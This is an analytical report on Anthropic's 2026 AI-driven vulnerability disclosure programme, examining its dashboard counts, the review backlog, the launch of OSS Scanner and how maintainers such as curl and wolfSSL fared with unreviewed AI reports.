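The ledger had 2,736 entries after the August update. Anthropic had marked 245 as withdrawn and two as duplicates, more than the 202 it had marked as fixed. Garrity wrote that this made him question the true positive rate, then 91.4%, and he thought it fitted Stenberg's experience with curl.

The inference is weak because a withdrawn finding is often a real flaw. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company may withdraw an entry because it retracted the finding, because the finding duplicated a known issue, or because someone edited the details, which created a new hash and a new entry. A duplicate still counts as a true positive under the November dashboard's definition, and an edited entry is still the same finding.

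For example, Anthropic withdrew its entry for MinIO's flaw on 19 August, as recorded in *ANT-2026-BRQZSDGZ · minio/minio* (2026), but MinIO had confirmed and fixed the flaw in April. Anthropic also closed *ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR · tryghost/ghost* (2026) by merging it with another entry for the same critical flaw in Ghost.

The ledger also includes direct reports, which no outside firm has reviewed. If Anthropic withdraws one of these because it was wrong, the true positive rate doesn't change. A withdrawal would lower the rate only if a firm had confirmed the finding and it later turned out to be false.

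The firms had reviewed at least 1,900 candidates by then. In the worst case, where all 245 withdrawn entries were false findings that the firms had wrongly confirmed, the rate would drop from 91.4% to about 78% at the lowest. The true effect is almost certainly much smaller. Comparing withdrawals with fixes is a poor way to measure accuracy, because the number of fixes depends mostly on how quickly maintainers work.

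Garrity's suspicion is still hard to rule out completely, because Anthropic shows only a hash and a date for entries it withdraws before revealing the finding. It also gives no reason for the MinIO withdrawal. Anthropic could answer him by publishing a count of withdrawals by reason, which would not expose any unpatched flaw.

Duplicates were a bigger problem than the two August entries suggested. In November Anthropic lowered several of its totals after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates of its own.

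### Apache wrote its threat models first

The best results came from the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports many widely used open-source projects. It prepared for the scans, then ran them on 230 of its code repositories over three days in August, using Claude Mythos 5, a newer model available to it through Project Glasswing. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) describes the process.

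Before the scans, the committees that run 75 Apache projects, which have more than 180 repositories in total, each wrote a threat model. They listed the most important parts of the software and the boundaries an attacker should not be able to cross. They also listed what the project trusts by design, what it leaves to whoever runs the software, and what is out of scope. Apache's security team then checked each threat model against the code.

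Scanning with a reviewed threat model cost about one-fifth less than scanning without one, because the model did less work to rediscover decisions the project had already made. Apache also reported few false positives. The scans found critical vulnerabilities, and each finding came with a separately reviewed draft patch. Apache ranked its reports by how soon a maintainer should fix each flaw, given how people run the software, so a severe flaw in code that nobody reaches did not go to the top.

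Apache gave no false-positive rate, and it published its account while the projects were still working through the findings. Anthropic had donated the scans, which may have made Apache judge them more generously. Apache also said that extra reviews could have removed some findings that the threat models already covered, so the model did not always follow those threat models. But Apache also had its own scanning system, which used several different models, and giving those models information about a project's design and deployment had sharply reduced false positives there too.

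Anthropic says that Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, also used Mythos Preview on its own systems and found 2,000 bugs, and that its team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Again, no rate has been published, but both organisations could compare the findings with how their software was meant to work.

### Which checks are hardest to drop

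Confirming that a bug exists seems to be the easiest part of the review to hand over to a model, at least when the bug causes a crash. Software can rerun the crash automatically. The firms rejected fewer than one in ten of the findings they saw, and even curl's maintainers found the ordinary bug reports accurate. The case for handing over confirmation is weaker for flaws that Claude has found only by reading code, and nobody has published a rejection rate for the candidates still in the backlog.

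Anthropic has made obvious mistakes with duplicates, but software can catch most of them without a person by searching public CVE records, a project's recent changes and Anthropic's own list of findings. It can also repeat the search on the day the report goes out, which matters more than having an expert look at the finding months earlier.

Severity is harder to judge, since it often depends on how people run the software. The firms lower Claude's inflated ratings, but probably not as far as maintainers would. A wrong rating does limited harm when a maintainer receives three reports and can read them all, but a maintainer who receives fifty will probably start with the ones marked critical. On Echo's figures, many of those would be rated too high.

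The hardest check to drop is whether a finding falls within the project's threat model. An error here can waste a maintainer's time on a report that should never have been sent, as happened with three of curl's five. Outside firms are not ideally placed to catch such errors, because the maintainers decided what the software should defend against. Apache had maintainers write those decisions down once, before the scan, instead of explaining them in reply to each report. curl had already documented the behaviour behind its three false positives, so the scan also has to use what maintainers write.

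## 2 October 2026: what the counts of 29,439 and 6,123 measure

Anthropic published the figures 29,439 and 6,123 on its disclosure dashboard on 2 October, six days before it launched OSS Scanner. It has since overwritten that version of the page. The exact numbers here come from a 9 October report by the news site Implicator.

The counts of 29,439 and 6,123 are very likely right. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported "over 29,000" candidates, of which people had reviewed "approximately 6,000". The 29,439 figure also falls between the 26,153 candidates Garrity recorded from the August version of the dashboard and the 37,966 Anthropic counted on 2 November.

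The 29,439 candidates come from all the Claude models in the disclosure programme and go back to 1 November 2025. In the launch announcement, Anthropic presented them as the work of "the last six months". That can't be true of all of them, because the six months before the announcement began on 8 April, and Anthropic had logged the wolfSSL certificate flaw and the Temporal flaw in March.

Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that "we" had discovered the candidates and reviewed about 6,000 of them, but the reviewers worked for the outside security firms that Anthropic pays. Anthropic said on the May dashboard that it triaged some findings itself, but in both May and November the count's label included only the firms' names.

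The dashboard showed 6,157 reports sent to maintainers as of 2 October. Of those, 1,333 had been reviewed by a firm before they were sent, and 4,824 had not. The OSS Scanner page is easier to misread. Anthropic wrote there that it sends reports to projects after human review, and that by October it "had reviewed over 6,000 such reports", so a reader could reasonably conclude that maintainers had received over 6,000 reviewed reports.

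### The backlog was flat until late August

The firms had reviewed 20.8% of the candidates by 2 October, up from 8% in May. That left 23,316 unreviewed.

In the 133 days from 22 May to 2 October, the number of candidates rose by 6,420 and the number of reviews by 4,223, or about 32 reviews a day. At that pace the firms would need two years to review the remaining 23,316, even if Claude found no more candidates. That is only slightly less than the 2.4 years VulnCheck estimated in June, four months earlier.

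The average doesn't show a change in late August. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) records that the number of reviews was 5,008 on 26 August. This figure and Garrity's count of candidates for the same version make it possible to split the period in two.

| Period | New candidates per day | Reviews per day | Unreviewed at the end |
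|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May to 26 August | 33 | 32 | 21,145 |
| 26 August to 2 October | 89 | 30 | 23,316 |

Over the summer, the firms reviewed almost as many candidates as Claude produced, so the backlog grew by only 26. Then Claude's output nearly tripled, while the firms kept reviewing at about the same rate.

The summer figures are a little uncertain because the May count included only candidates found by Mythos Preview, so some of those counted as new may have been found by other models before then.

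Thirty-two reviews a day is about seven per firm per working day, including the time to write up the real flaws. If professional reviewers took the two to eight hours per report that Robinson estimated for maintainers, the 23,316 candidates would need between 47,000 and 187,000 hours of work. To finish within a year, Anthropic would have to pay for about 25 to 105 full-time reviewers. This is a rough estimate and skilled reviewers are scarce, but money could at least reduce the shortage.

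Some of the backlog may be duplicates, which can be removed without an expert judging whether the flaw is real. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic had marked 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in its disclosure ledger as duplicates by November. If the same share of the unreviewed candidates were duplicates, about 5,200 of them could be removed this way. The ledger isn't a random sample, so the true share could be quite different.

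The 23,316 also includes findings that maintainers already had. Subtracting the 4,824 direct reports leaves about 18,500 candidates that had reached neither a firm nor a maintainer. In May that number was about 20,000. So although the unreviewed backlog grew, the number of candidates that nobody outside Anthropic had seen actually fell, because Anthropic was sending more of them straight to maintainers. (This assumes that no firm had also reviewed a direct report. If some had, the October figure would be higher.)

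### The unreviewed candidates could hold 2,330 real flaws or 20,980

The importance of the backlog depends on how many of the candidates are real, which nobody knows. The table applies three possible shares of real flaws to the 23,316 candidates. Its last column gives the time maintainers would need to patch the real flaws at their pace between May and October, about three a day.

| Share that is real | Real flaws | False candidates | Time to patch the real ones |
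|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 20,980 | about 2,330 | 18 years |
| 50% | about 11,660 | about 11,660 | 10 years |
| 10% | about 2,330 | about 20,980 | 2 years |

No published figure shows which of these rows is correct, because the firms did not review a random sample of the candidates. Even with the confirmed findings included, anywhere from about 19% to 98% of all 29,439 candidates could be real.

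Whether human review is worth the effort depends heavily on the share of reports that are real. If 90% are real, a maintainer who receives ten unchecked reports wastes time on one, and a firm's check adds little beyond a better severity rating. If 10% are real, the maintainer wastes time on nine, which is close to what Daniel Stenberg was getting from chatbots in 2025.

Anthropic may already have much of the evidence it needs. Maintainers have received thousands of direct reports that no firm had selected or checked, and those who replied will often have said whether the flaw was real. But Anthropic publishes only how many reports maintainers acknowledged and patched, not how many they rejected. A count of rejections would be the closest available substitute for an error rate for unreviewed findings, though an imperfect one, because the projects that ask for unchecked reports may differ from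 the others.

Even at 10%, the backlog would hold more than four times as many real flaws as maintainers had patched by October.

### Findings wait for review, then for a report, then for a patch

These three queues have grown at very different rates.

| Findings waiting for | 22 May | 2 October | Leaving the queue per day | Time to clear at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's review | 21,119 | 23,316 | 32 | 2 years |
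| A report, after a firm has confirmed them | up to 1,259 | up to about 4,300 | 6.5 | 1.8 years |
| A patch, after a report | 1,499 | 5,641 | 3 | 5 years |

The times assume that nothing new joins the queue, so they are only useful for comparing one queue with another.

The middle row is an estimate, because the October count of confirmed findings doesn't seem to have survived. EconoTimes gives 4,576 for 26 August, and the November dashboard has 6,009. The firms' confirmation rate was 91.4% in August and 94.2% in November. Applying those rates to the 2 October count of 6,123 reviews gives between 5,600 and 5,770 confirmed findings. Anthropic had reported 1,333 of them, which leaves roughly 4,270 to 4,440 unreported.

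In the counts used for this estimate, the number of confirmed findings rose by 1,433 between August and November, but the number of reviewed findings rose by only 1,368. The firms can't have confirmed more new findings than they reviewed, so either they reversed at least 65 earlier rejections or Anthropic removed some rejected findings from the total. Anthropic's list of changes between updates doesn't include this one. Revisions to old results therefore account for about one percentage point of the 2.8-point rise in the true positive rate.

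Some of the 4,300 findings will never need a report because they are known flaws or ones the maintainer is unlikely to fix. But even after subtracting all 1,654 duplicates on the November ledger, most of which probably came from other parts of the programme, about 2,600 would remain, more than twice the highest possible figure for May.

From May to October the firms confirmed about 30 findings a day, and Anthropic reported between six and seven of them to maintainers. Most of the reviewers' work over those four months therefore went into findings that Anthropic had not yet reported.

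The queue for patches looks the worst, but it is also the hardest to interpret. By 2 October, maintainers had patched 516 of the 6,157 reported findings, or 8.4%, but many of the reports were probably very recent. The August ledger listed about 2,300 findings that Anthropic had reported, including those already fixed. If the ledger was complete, Anthropic sent more than 3,800 reports in the next five weeks, and few maintainers could have patched those by 2 October. The 516 patches would be about 22% of the 2,300 older reports. But the ledger was probably incomplete, since it listed fewer than half as many patches as the dashboard, so the fair figure is somewhere between 8% and 22%.

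Some patches are also missing from the count. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic by November, while Anthropic's ledger listed 230. His list may include flaws from outside the disclosure programme, and a CVE does not always mean that a patch exists. Even if Anthropic had missed 200 patches, the queue would still have had more than 5,400 reports.

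Some of the 5,641 reports in the queue don't need a patch, because the flaw is trivial or doesn't exist. A maintainer who leaves a minor crash alone to work on something more important may be making the right decision.

### What would happen if the firms worked twice as fast

If Anthropic doubled the number of reviewers, the firms would check 64 candidates a day instead of 32. They would confirm about 60 a day if the additional candidates were as likely to be confirmed as the earlier ones. Anthropic would still report six or seven a day, so the queue of confirmed but unreported findings would grow by more than 50 a day instead of about 23.

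Even if only half of the extra candidates were real, the queue would still grow by about 39 a day. If one in ten were real, it would grow by about 26 a day. The queue would get shorter only if Anthropic also sent reports faster. The additional reports would then join the 5,641 that maintainers had yet to patch.

Faster review would still help, because a critical flaw that nobody has checked looks the same as thousands of false alarms. Once a firm confirms the flaw, Anthropic can move it to the front of the queue. Reviewers are therefore most useful when they check the candidates that Claude rates highest. In May there were about 4,450 unchecked candidates rated high or critical, and the firms carried out 4,223 reviews between then and October, so they could have checked nearly all of those candidates if they had reviewed nothing else.

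The firms also reviewed findings that Claude had rated medium or low. These made up 438 (23%) of the 1,868 firm-reviewed findings that Anthropic compared on the November dashboard. In May, only about one in twelve reviewed candidates had such a rating. The comparison is loose because the November group leaves out findings Anthropic did not plan to report. Still, it would be strange to spend so much of the firms' time on lesser flaws if hundreds of possibly critical ones were waiting for a reviewer.

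### 78% of reports had already skipped the firms

The 4,824 direct reports were 78% of everything Anthropic had sent to maintainers by 2 October, compared with 71% in May. Direct reports made up about four-fifths of the increase between those dates. Anthropic was therefore already sending most of its findings unreviewed before it launched OSS Scanner, which gives projects a standard way to sign up for such reports.

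The October share is somewhat too high, because it includes duplicates and withdrawn findings that Anthropic stopped counting in November. The number of direct reports then fell from 4,824 to 3,225, so at least 1,599 of the October reports should not have been counted. Without them the share would be about 71%, the same as in May.

Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. VulnCheck takes the duplicates as a sign that findings wait so long that other people find and fix the same flaws first. This does happen, as the Temporal flaw showed, but Anthropic's label does not cover such cases. A maintainer who received a duplicate probably got two reports of the same flaw from Anthropic. An outside reviewer, or a program that compared new reports with old ones, might have noticed the repetition.

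A share above 70% is also hard to reconcile with the human review that Anthropic promises in its disclosure policy, unless its staff had checked a large part of the direct reports, as they did with the wolfSSL certificate flaw.

It is also unclear whether every maintainer who received unchecked reports had asked for them. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said at the launch that nearly 5,000 unverified reports had gone to maintainers who requested bulk submissions, which would cover all 4,824. In May the dashboard's label for this count included the words "at their request". By November those words had gone, and the explanation below said that direct disclosure "also happens when maintainers specifically request" untriaged findings. The word "also" implies that Anthropic sends some direct reports for other reasons. It may just be careless editing, but sending unrequested reports would be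 a real change, and Anthropic's researchers had promised in April to announce any loosening of human review in advance.

### Reviewers' time or maintainers' time

Anthropic said it launched OSS Scanner because it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate" its findings. The alternative is that maintainers can't deal with the reports any faster, however quickly the firms work.

If a lack of reviewers is holding the programme back, Anthropic should be able to report flaws soon after the firms confirm them, so few confirmed findings should be waiting, and the reports should lead to patches at a reasonable rate. If maintainers' time is the limit, confirmed findings should pile up while Anthropic waits for projects to catch up, and sending more reports should produce few extra patches.

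The October counts fit the second explanation better. The number of confirmed but unreported findings had roughly tripled since May, while the review backlog had grown by a tenth. Patching slowed from about 3.4 findings a day between May and late August to 2.6 a day from then until 2 October, although maintainers seem to have been receiving many more reports in the later period. The drop itself means little, because five weeks is a short time and patches lag behind reports, but there was no sign yet that more reports were leading to more fixes.

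Anthropic has described the problem the same way. In May it was already worried about overloading maintainers, even at what it called a "relatively slow pace of disclosures" in remarks that SecurityWeek quoted. By October it had sent almost four times as many reports. Anthropic says in the dashboard's glossary that its teams decide whom to contact partly by how many reports a maintainer already has, so it holds some findings back because maintainers are busy. In November, it acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed its 90-day deadline without public disclosure, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. That delay began after Anthropic reported the flaws, so the firms' review can't explain it.

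A third possibility, consistent with Anthropic's phrase "capacity limitations", is that it may lack the staff to send reports and follow them up. Writing the reports should not be the problem, because the firms do that for the flaws they confirm, but somebody still has to contact hundreds of projects, answer questions and keep track of deadlines. Anthropic could settle this without revealing any flaw by publishing how many confirmed findings are waiting to be sent to projects that have no other open reports. A large number would mean that Anthropic is short of staff, while if nearly all the waiting findings are for projects with a long list of unpatched flaws, the maintainers are short of time.

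The argument that reviewers limit how quickly vulnerabilities get fixed is strongest for well-staffed projects like Firefox, where waiting for a firm to check a report may only delay the fix. If a volunteer already has twenty confirmed reports to deal with, quicker review only adds more.

The programme therefore probably has more than one bottleneck. Review limits how fast some maintainers learn of flaws in their projects, and maintainers' time limits how fast most flaws get fixed. The conditions for joining OSS Scanner are consistent with this. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that Anthropic intends the service for teams that already keep up with verified high- and critical-severity reports and have time to investigate more.

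## 8 October 2026: OSS Scanner sends reports without human review

Anthropic attributed the backlog to a shortage of reviewers, and it designed OSS Scanner to work around that shortage without adding any. Projects that want their reports sooner can get them directly from the model and check them themselves.

The idea comes from OSS-Fuzz, which Google has used to continuously fuzz important open-source projects since 2016. A fuzzer reports only crashes it has caused, and OSS-Fuzz has almost no false positives, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. Claude can also report flaws it infers from reading the code, and those inferences may be wrong. Anthropic points to progress on CyberGym, an academic benchmark on which language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in early 2025 and over 85% in 2026. But a model that finds most of the flaws in a test can still send many wrong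 or trivial reports.

### From a build file to a bundle of reports

A core maintainer applies by opening a pull request (a proposed change) on Anthropic's public GitHub repository for the service. The project must supply its code's location, a contact address and a Dockerfile (a script that installs everything the software depends on and builds it). Nobody at Anthropic checks the reports, but according to *OSS Scanner: Anthropic verschiebt die Triage* (2026), by the German site KIberblick, staff check by hand that the applicant is a core maintainer.

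According to Pogorelec, maintainers can also tell the scanner which parts of the software are worth testing, which inputs an attacker might control, how the project rates severity and what sort of patch its developers want.

Claude then searches the code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no internet connection, so an attack it tries can't reach a real system. Without a connection, it also can't look up public CVE records during the scan, although Anthropic could do that afterwards. Other AI agents cross-check the findings before they go out.

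The project receives the results in one email. Each report includes an explanation of the bug and a reproducer, which is a file or script that triggers it. Where possible, the report also includes the change that introduced the bug and a suggested patch. Later scans look for new flaws and any that earlier scans missed. How often they run depends partly on demand and on how widely people use the software.

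The table compares these features with the steps of the human check.

| Part of the human check | What OSS Scanner provides | What the maintainer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the flaw | A reproducer | Run it and decide whether anyone would use the software that way |
| Deciding whether the flaw is real | A cross-check by other agents | Confirm the bug, and decide whether the project defends against such an attack |
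| Rating its severity | The model's rating, with the project's guidance if it gave any | Correct the rating |
| Looking for duplicates and existing fixes | Possibly some filtering by the agents | Compare the report with earlier reports and fixes |
| Writing the report | A model-written explanation, usually a long one | Find the main point in it |
| Suggesting a patch | A draft in many cases | Test it, and often rewrite it |
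| Agreeing on a pace | Nothing before the first bundle | Spread the work out |

The reproducer replaces more of the human review than any other part of the report. If a program crashes when the maintainer runs the reproducer, the bug exists, and an outside firm's opinion would add little on that point. Identifying the change that introduced the bug goes beyond the usual check and helps a project work out which releases are affected.

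The guidance matters most for checking whether a finding falls within the project's threat model, which is the hardest check to omit. Writing it resembles what Apache's committees did before their August scans, except that Apache's security team reviewed each threat model against the code, and OSS Scanner lets maintainers decide how much guidance to write. If they write none, Claude has to guess what the project defends against.

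### Who can join

Anthropic accepts established projects that have "a critical impact on infrastructure and user security", a standard it took from OSS-Fuzz. It decides case by case, based mainly on how exposed the software is to remote attacks and how many people and other projects depend on it. It also considers a project's age, how often its developers update it, its licence and its score on an index of how critical open-source projects are. New projects and copies of existing ones usually don't qualify.

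Two days after the launch, the repository listed nine projects, including Bitcoin Core (the main software of the Bitcoin network), Homebrew (which installs programs on Macs) and NSS (the cryptography library in Firefox).

A project's capacity to handle reports matters as much as its importance. Anthropic acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed by reports, and says it built the service for those that can keep up with verified reports of high- and critical-severity flaws. This makes sense, because a team that can quickly fix a confirmed flaw loses the most by waiting for someone else to confirm it.

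Anthropic also says that signing up has "little downside" for eligible projects. That is a bit optimistic, since a project might not know how many reports it will get until the first email arrives.

### No deadline until a person has checked the finding

Unreviewed findings from OSS Scanner are not subject to the 90-day deadline in Anthropic's normal disclosure policy. If Anthropic later validates a finding through its disclosure programme, a 90-day period may begin when it tells the maintainers, according to Pogorelec.

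A deadline on unchecked reports would be unfair, because the maintainer would have to investigate every false one on Anthropic's schedule to be sure none was a real flaw about to become public. KIberblick accepts this but points out a drawback: if a real flaw gets lost in a pile of reports, it has no deadline and nobody follows it up. The report stays in the project's inbox and Anthropic's database, while the software's users know nothing about it.

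Anthropic could reduce this risk without setting a deadline for every finding. For example, it could have a firm check any critical finding that a project hasn't answered within a month, and start the normal 90 days if the flaw is real. Only a few findings would need this if most enrolled projects keep up as well as Anthropic expects.

A project can pause the reports by adding one line to its settings file, or leave by deleting its folder from the repository. Either change requires another pull request. Projects that leave go back to receiving only the reports that Anthropic sends under its standard process.

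The agreement puts most of the risk on the project. Maintainers are responsible for checking every report and every patch before changing their code. The agreement warns that a report may describe something harmless as a vulnerability, and that patches may be incomplete or may "impair or break functionality". Anthropic limits its total liability to $1,000. The reports are Anthropic's confidential material, and maintainers must keep each one secret until they fix the flaw.

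Anthropic's consumer terms also apply, and they allow the company to train its models on inputs and outputs. The code is already public, so for most projects this matters less than it would for a company with private code. But if the inputs include the guidance that maintainers write, or their corrections to the reports, volunteers may be helping to improve a commercial product.

### The pre-launch test: 88% or 99%

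Before the launch, Anthropic had the penetration testers who normally check its reports assess 97 findings from an early version of the scanner. The findings came from 48 projects, and Claude had rated all 97 critical or high. The testers judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for a disclosure report. Another 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid.

The scanner's success rate depends on whether duplicates count as successes. The disclosure dashboard includes them in its true positive rate, which gives 96 correct findings out of 97, or 99%. Counting only the findings that Anthropic would have reported gives 88%. The lower figure is more useful to a maintainer, who gains nothing from a second report of the same bug.

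KIberblick notes that Anthropic expects more than 90% of the running service's findings to be correct. The early version missed that target under the stricter definition of "correct" but easily beat it under the looser one, so the target means little unless Anthropic says how it counts duplicates.

The testers would have stopped 12 of the 97 reports, or about one in eight, which also gives an idea of what human review was achieving for serious findings. Anthropic would have to pay for roughly eight reviews to spare maintainers one useless report, and the maintainers would still have to examine the other seven. That is a strong argument for skipping the review if a project has its own security engineers, but a weaker one for a volunteer who would also have relied on the reviewer's severity rating and a clearly written report.

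However, the sample is small. One of the 97 findings was invalid, but the true share of invalid findings could plausibly be as high as 5 or 6%. The scanner has also changed since the test, and people working for Anthropic judged whether the findings were valid. The projects' own maintainers might have been harsher, as they were about the severity of earlier findings. Anthropic says that maintainers have complained about inflated severity ratings and that the scanner has misunderstood what some projects defend against.

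The test's biggest limitation is that it left out medium- and low-severity findings. These made up almost three-quarters of the candidates that Claude had produced in the disclosure programme by May. If OSS Scanner's results have a similar mix, most of the reports that a project receives will be of severities the test didn't cover.

### What maintainers told Anthropic

Anthropic also quoted maintainers who had received unreviewed findings. Todd Ouska of wolfSSL, the cryptography company whose certificate flaw Claude had found in March, said that 72 of the 74 reports it received were valid and that five became CVEs. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports another widely used cryptography library, called the AI reports of 18 months earlier "appalling" but said that Anthropic's reports, including the raw model output, were as good as those people send and sometimes better. He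 added that an engineer can immediately verify a report that includes a working exploit.

Daniel Stenberg said the scanner had found "one of the worst curl vulnerabilities reported in the last few years". His praise is the most persuasive because he was unimpressed by the Mythos scan of curl in May.

Anthropic chose which projects to quote, and it had little reason to include one that regretted taking part. The projects it quoted, including PostgreSQL, are also unusually capable. wolfSSL says it has historically fixed reported vulnerabilities in about 36 hours on average. It has also long run its own AI scanners, and it says they are why it receives far fewer reports than other projects. Its experience is therefore good evidence that the service works for the teams Anthropic built it for, but not that it works for a library that two people maintain in the evenings.

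Of the 72 valid reports in Ouska's figures, only five led to a CVE. Some of the others may have shared a CVE or been waiting for one, but wolfSSL probably did not consider most of them worth a CVE.

### curl receives 45 reports at once

The fullest independent account is *curl on OSS-Scanner*, in which Stenberg (2026) published his project's results on 18 November. A curl maintainer had applied at the end of October, and Anthropic quickly accepted. On 5 November the project received an automated email with the subject "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". The reports also included 23 ordinary bugs, which the team had not yet analysed when Stenberg published.

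The scanner had rated one of the 45 findings medium and the other 44 low. curl's maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, including the medium one, and rated all five low. They judged 36 to be "just bugs" and three not to be bugs. In the remaining finding, the scanner mistook correct code for a flaw, and the suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability described in the report.

The results look quite similar to wolfSSL's, although Anthropic used wolfSSL's as a recommendation and Stenberg was disappointed with his.

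| Reports | Real problems | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| 97 critical and high findings before launch | 96 (99%) | 85 met Anthropic's disclosure standard (88%) |
| 74 reports to wolfSSL | 72 (97%) | 5 became CVEs (7%) |
| 45 reports to curl | 41 (91%) | 5 confirmed as vulnerabilities (11%) |

The last column uses a different test in each row, so its percentages aren't directly comparable. But in all three, more than nine in ten reports described something real. For the two projects, only about one in ten was serious enough to count as a security flaw.

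Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. Of the scanner's reports, 80% described an ordinary bug, compared with about 43% of the other reports curl received in 2026. Part of this difference is because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, and the team now dismisses more problems that are too unlikely to matter.

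VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity had already used an interim count from curl, which had rejected 19 of 34 reports, to question Anthropic's true positive rate. That rate comes from findings that the outside firms reviewed in the disclosure programme, so OSS Scanner's results can't raise or lower it. Many of the rejected reports also described real bugs. Curl's experience shows that reports can have a high true positive rate even when very few of them improve anyone's security.

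Human review would not necessarily have removed the 36 ordinary bugs, because the firms count a bug as real even if the maintainer won't treat it as a vulnerability. But the firms usually start with critical and high-severity findings, which would have kept most of the 36 from reaching curl. For low-severity findings, human review mainly set priorities, and with OSS Scanner the maintainers have to do that themselves.

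A minimum severity would restore some of that filter. If curl had received only findings that the scanner rated medium or above, it would have got one report instead of 45, and that report described a real vulnerability. It would have missed four other real vulnerabilities, all of low severity.

### How much work the reports caused

Assessing a report takes hours to days, according to Stenberg's slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). Good reports take longer than bad ones because they deserve a proper look. Once the team has confirmed a problem, the fix is usually quick. So the assessment that OSS Scanner leaves to maintainers is often the slow part of the work.

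Christopher Robinson estimates that maintainers in general spend two to eight hours on each report. At that rate, the curl team would have spent 90 to 360 hours on its 45 reports, or 18 to 72 hours for each confirmed vulnerability. That is a little under half the time per vulnerability that the same estimate gives for the slop of 2025. The reports also included 36 ordinary bugs, though many of these were theoretical problems that no user had run into.

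The reports were slow to read even with reproducers. Stenberg found them excessively long, even when the problem was simple, and thought human reporters still wrote much better ones. A few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to work through the report and write the fix.

By 18 November the team had reached a first verdict on all 45 reports and dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems, about two a day. Maintainers across Anthropic's entire disclosure programme had patched about three findings a day between May and October. The curl problems were minor and probably easier to fix, but a willing project can deal with reports very quickly when nobody else has to check the findings first.

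Anthropic's disclosure policy has a rule about pacing large batches, but curl received all its reports in one email. Stenberg passed them on to his team over several days to soften the impact. He wrote that it seemed reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

### Does OSS Scanner shift work onto unpaid people?

KIberblick argues that OSS Scanner only moves the bottleneck. Anthropic can't check its own model's output fast enough, so it passes the job to the people who also have to write the fixes. Many of them are volunteers, and Anthropic doesn't pay them for the checking. Garrity makes the same criticism.

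Anthropic's best reply is that every project has asked for the reports. Maintainers had requested unreviewed findings before the service existed, and they can pause it at any time. Stenberg wrote of curl that 45 reports were a lot, "but sure, we did ask them to do this".

A project can choose whether to enrol, but after that it has to read every report it receives. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg explains why curl can't ignore a report of a real vulnerability, whoever or whatever found it. Ignoring one would leave users exposed, and some of the maintainers sell support contracts that require secure releases.

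Stenberg also thinks that if curl hadn't asked for the scan, somebody else would probably have found the same problems and reported them separately. All of the hundreds of vulnerability reports curl had received in the previous few months had involved AI. A project in this position that declines OSS Scanner might only get the same findings later, from many people who each need an answer. One sender that removes its own duplicates would be an improvement. This argument for the service is much weaker for obscure software that few other people are scanning.

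Another reply is that working reproducers make it quick to confirm that a bug exists, and Arapov's experience supports this. But they don't show whether the bug is a vulnerability, and deciding that took up most of the curl maintainers' attention. Stenberg says AI tools are still bad at telling bugs from vulnerabilities, and that human reporters are too.

Anthropic can also say that the new arrangement is voluntary. The outside firms continue to review findings for other projects, starting with the most serious. KIberblick objects that the service therefore helps those who need it least, while a small library that many programs depend on has to wait until a reviewer is free. But a flaw in a large project can affect the most people, and if large projects check their findings themselves, the firms could spend more of their time on small ones. Anthropic hasn't promised this, and the benefit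 may be modest because some of the large projects were already taking direct reports.

The objection is therefore strongest against Anthropic's description of the service. OSS Scanner gets findings to capable projects sooner, and those projects have good reasons to want them. But it does not reduce the checking people have to do, and it probably increases it for low-severity findings, because the firms would never have reached most of them.

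### Grants, credits and automated triage

Money is the most direct remedy. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI to help maintainers triage the large number of reports and fix the vulnerabilities. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation manage the money. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, called such commitments "a genuine start" and recommended similar support for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund and GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund.

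At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, $12.5 million would pay for 125,000 hours of work. Triaging Anthropic's October backlog once would take between 47,000 and 187,000 hours. The grants are therefore large enough to help substantially, but they also have to pay for patches and for handling reports from every other company and researcher.

In August Anthropic committed another $35 million to open-source security, in credits for using Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). The credits can help a project assess reports or draft patches, but they don't pay maintainers for the time they spend reading the results. Most of Anthropic's original commitment in April was also in credits. If people's time is the scarce resource, as Anthropic says, more of the support should be in cash.

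Automated triage could make the credits more useful. Anthropic has published a toolkit for threat modelling, scanning, triage and patching that anyone can adapt, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. A project could use it to check incoming reports against its own threat model before a person reads them. This would help most with findings like those at curl, where the bugs were real but it was unclear whether they mattered. But the project would have to rely on one model to assess another model's reports, and wrongly dismissing a serious flaw would do more harm than leaving maintainers with a long list of trivial ones.

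Google's engineers review every patch from its CodeMender tool before sending it during the beta phase, according to tl;dr sec. CodeMender takes crashes that OSS-Fuzz has found, works out the cause, writes a patch, and tests whether the patched program still builds and works, and no longer crashes. Maintainers therefore receive a tested fix that a person has read, which leaves them much less to do than a typical OSS Scanner report. The service is narrower than OSS Scanner, covering only memory errors in the programming languages C and C++, where a crash is strong evidence that the bug is real. Google's engineers could also become a bottleneck if the number of patches grew as quickly as the number of Anthropic's candidates has.

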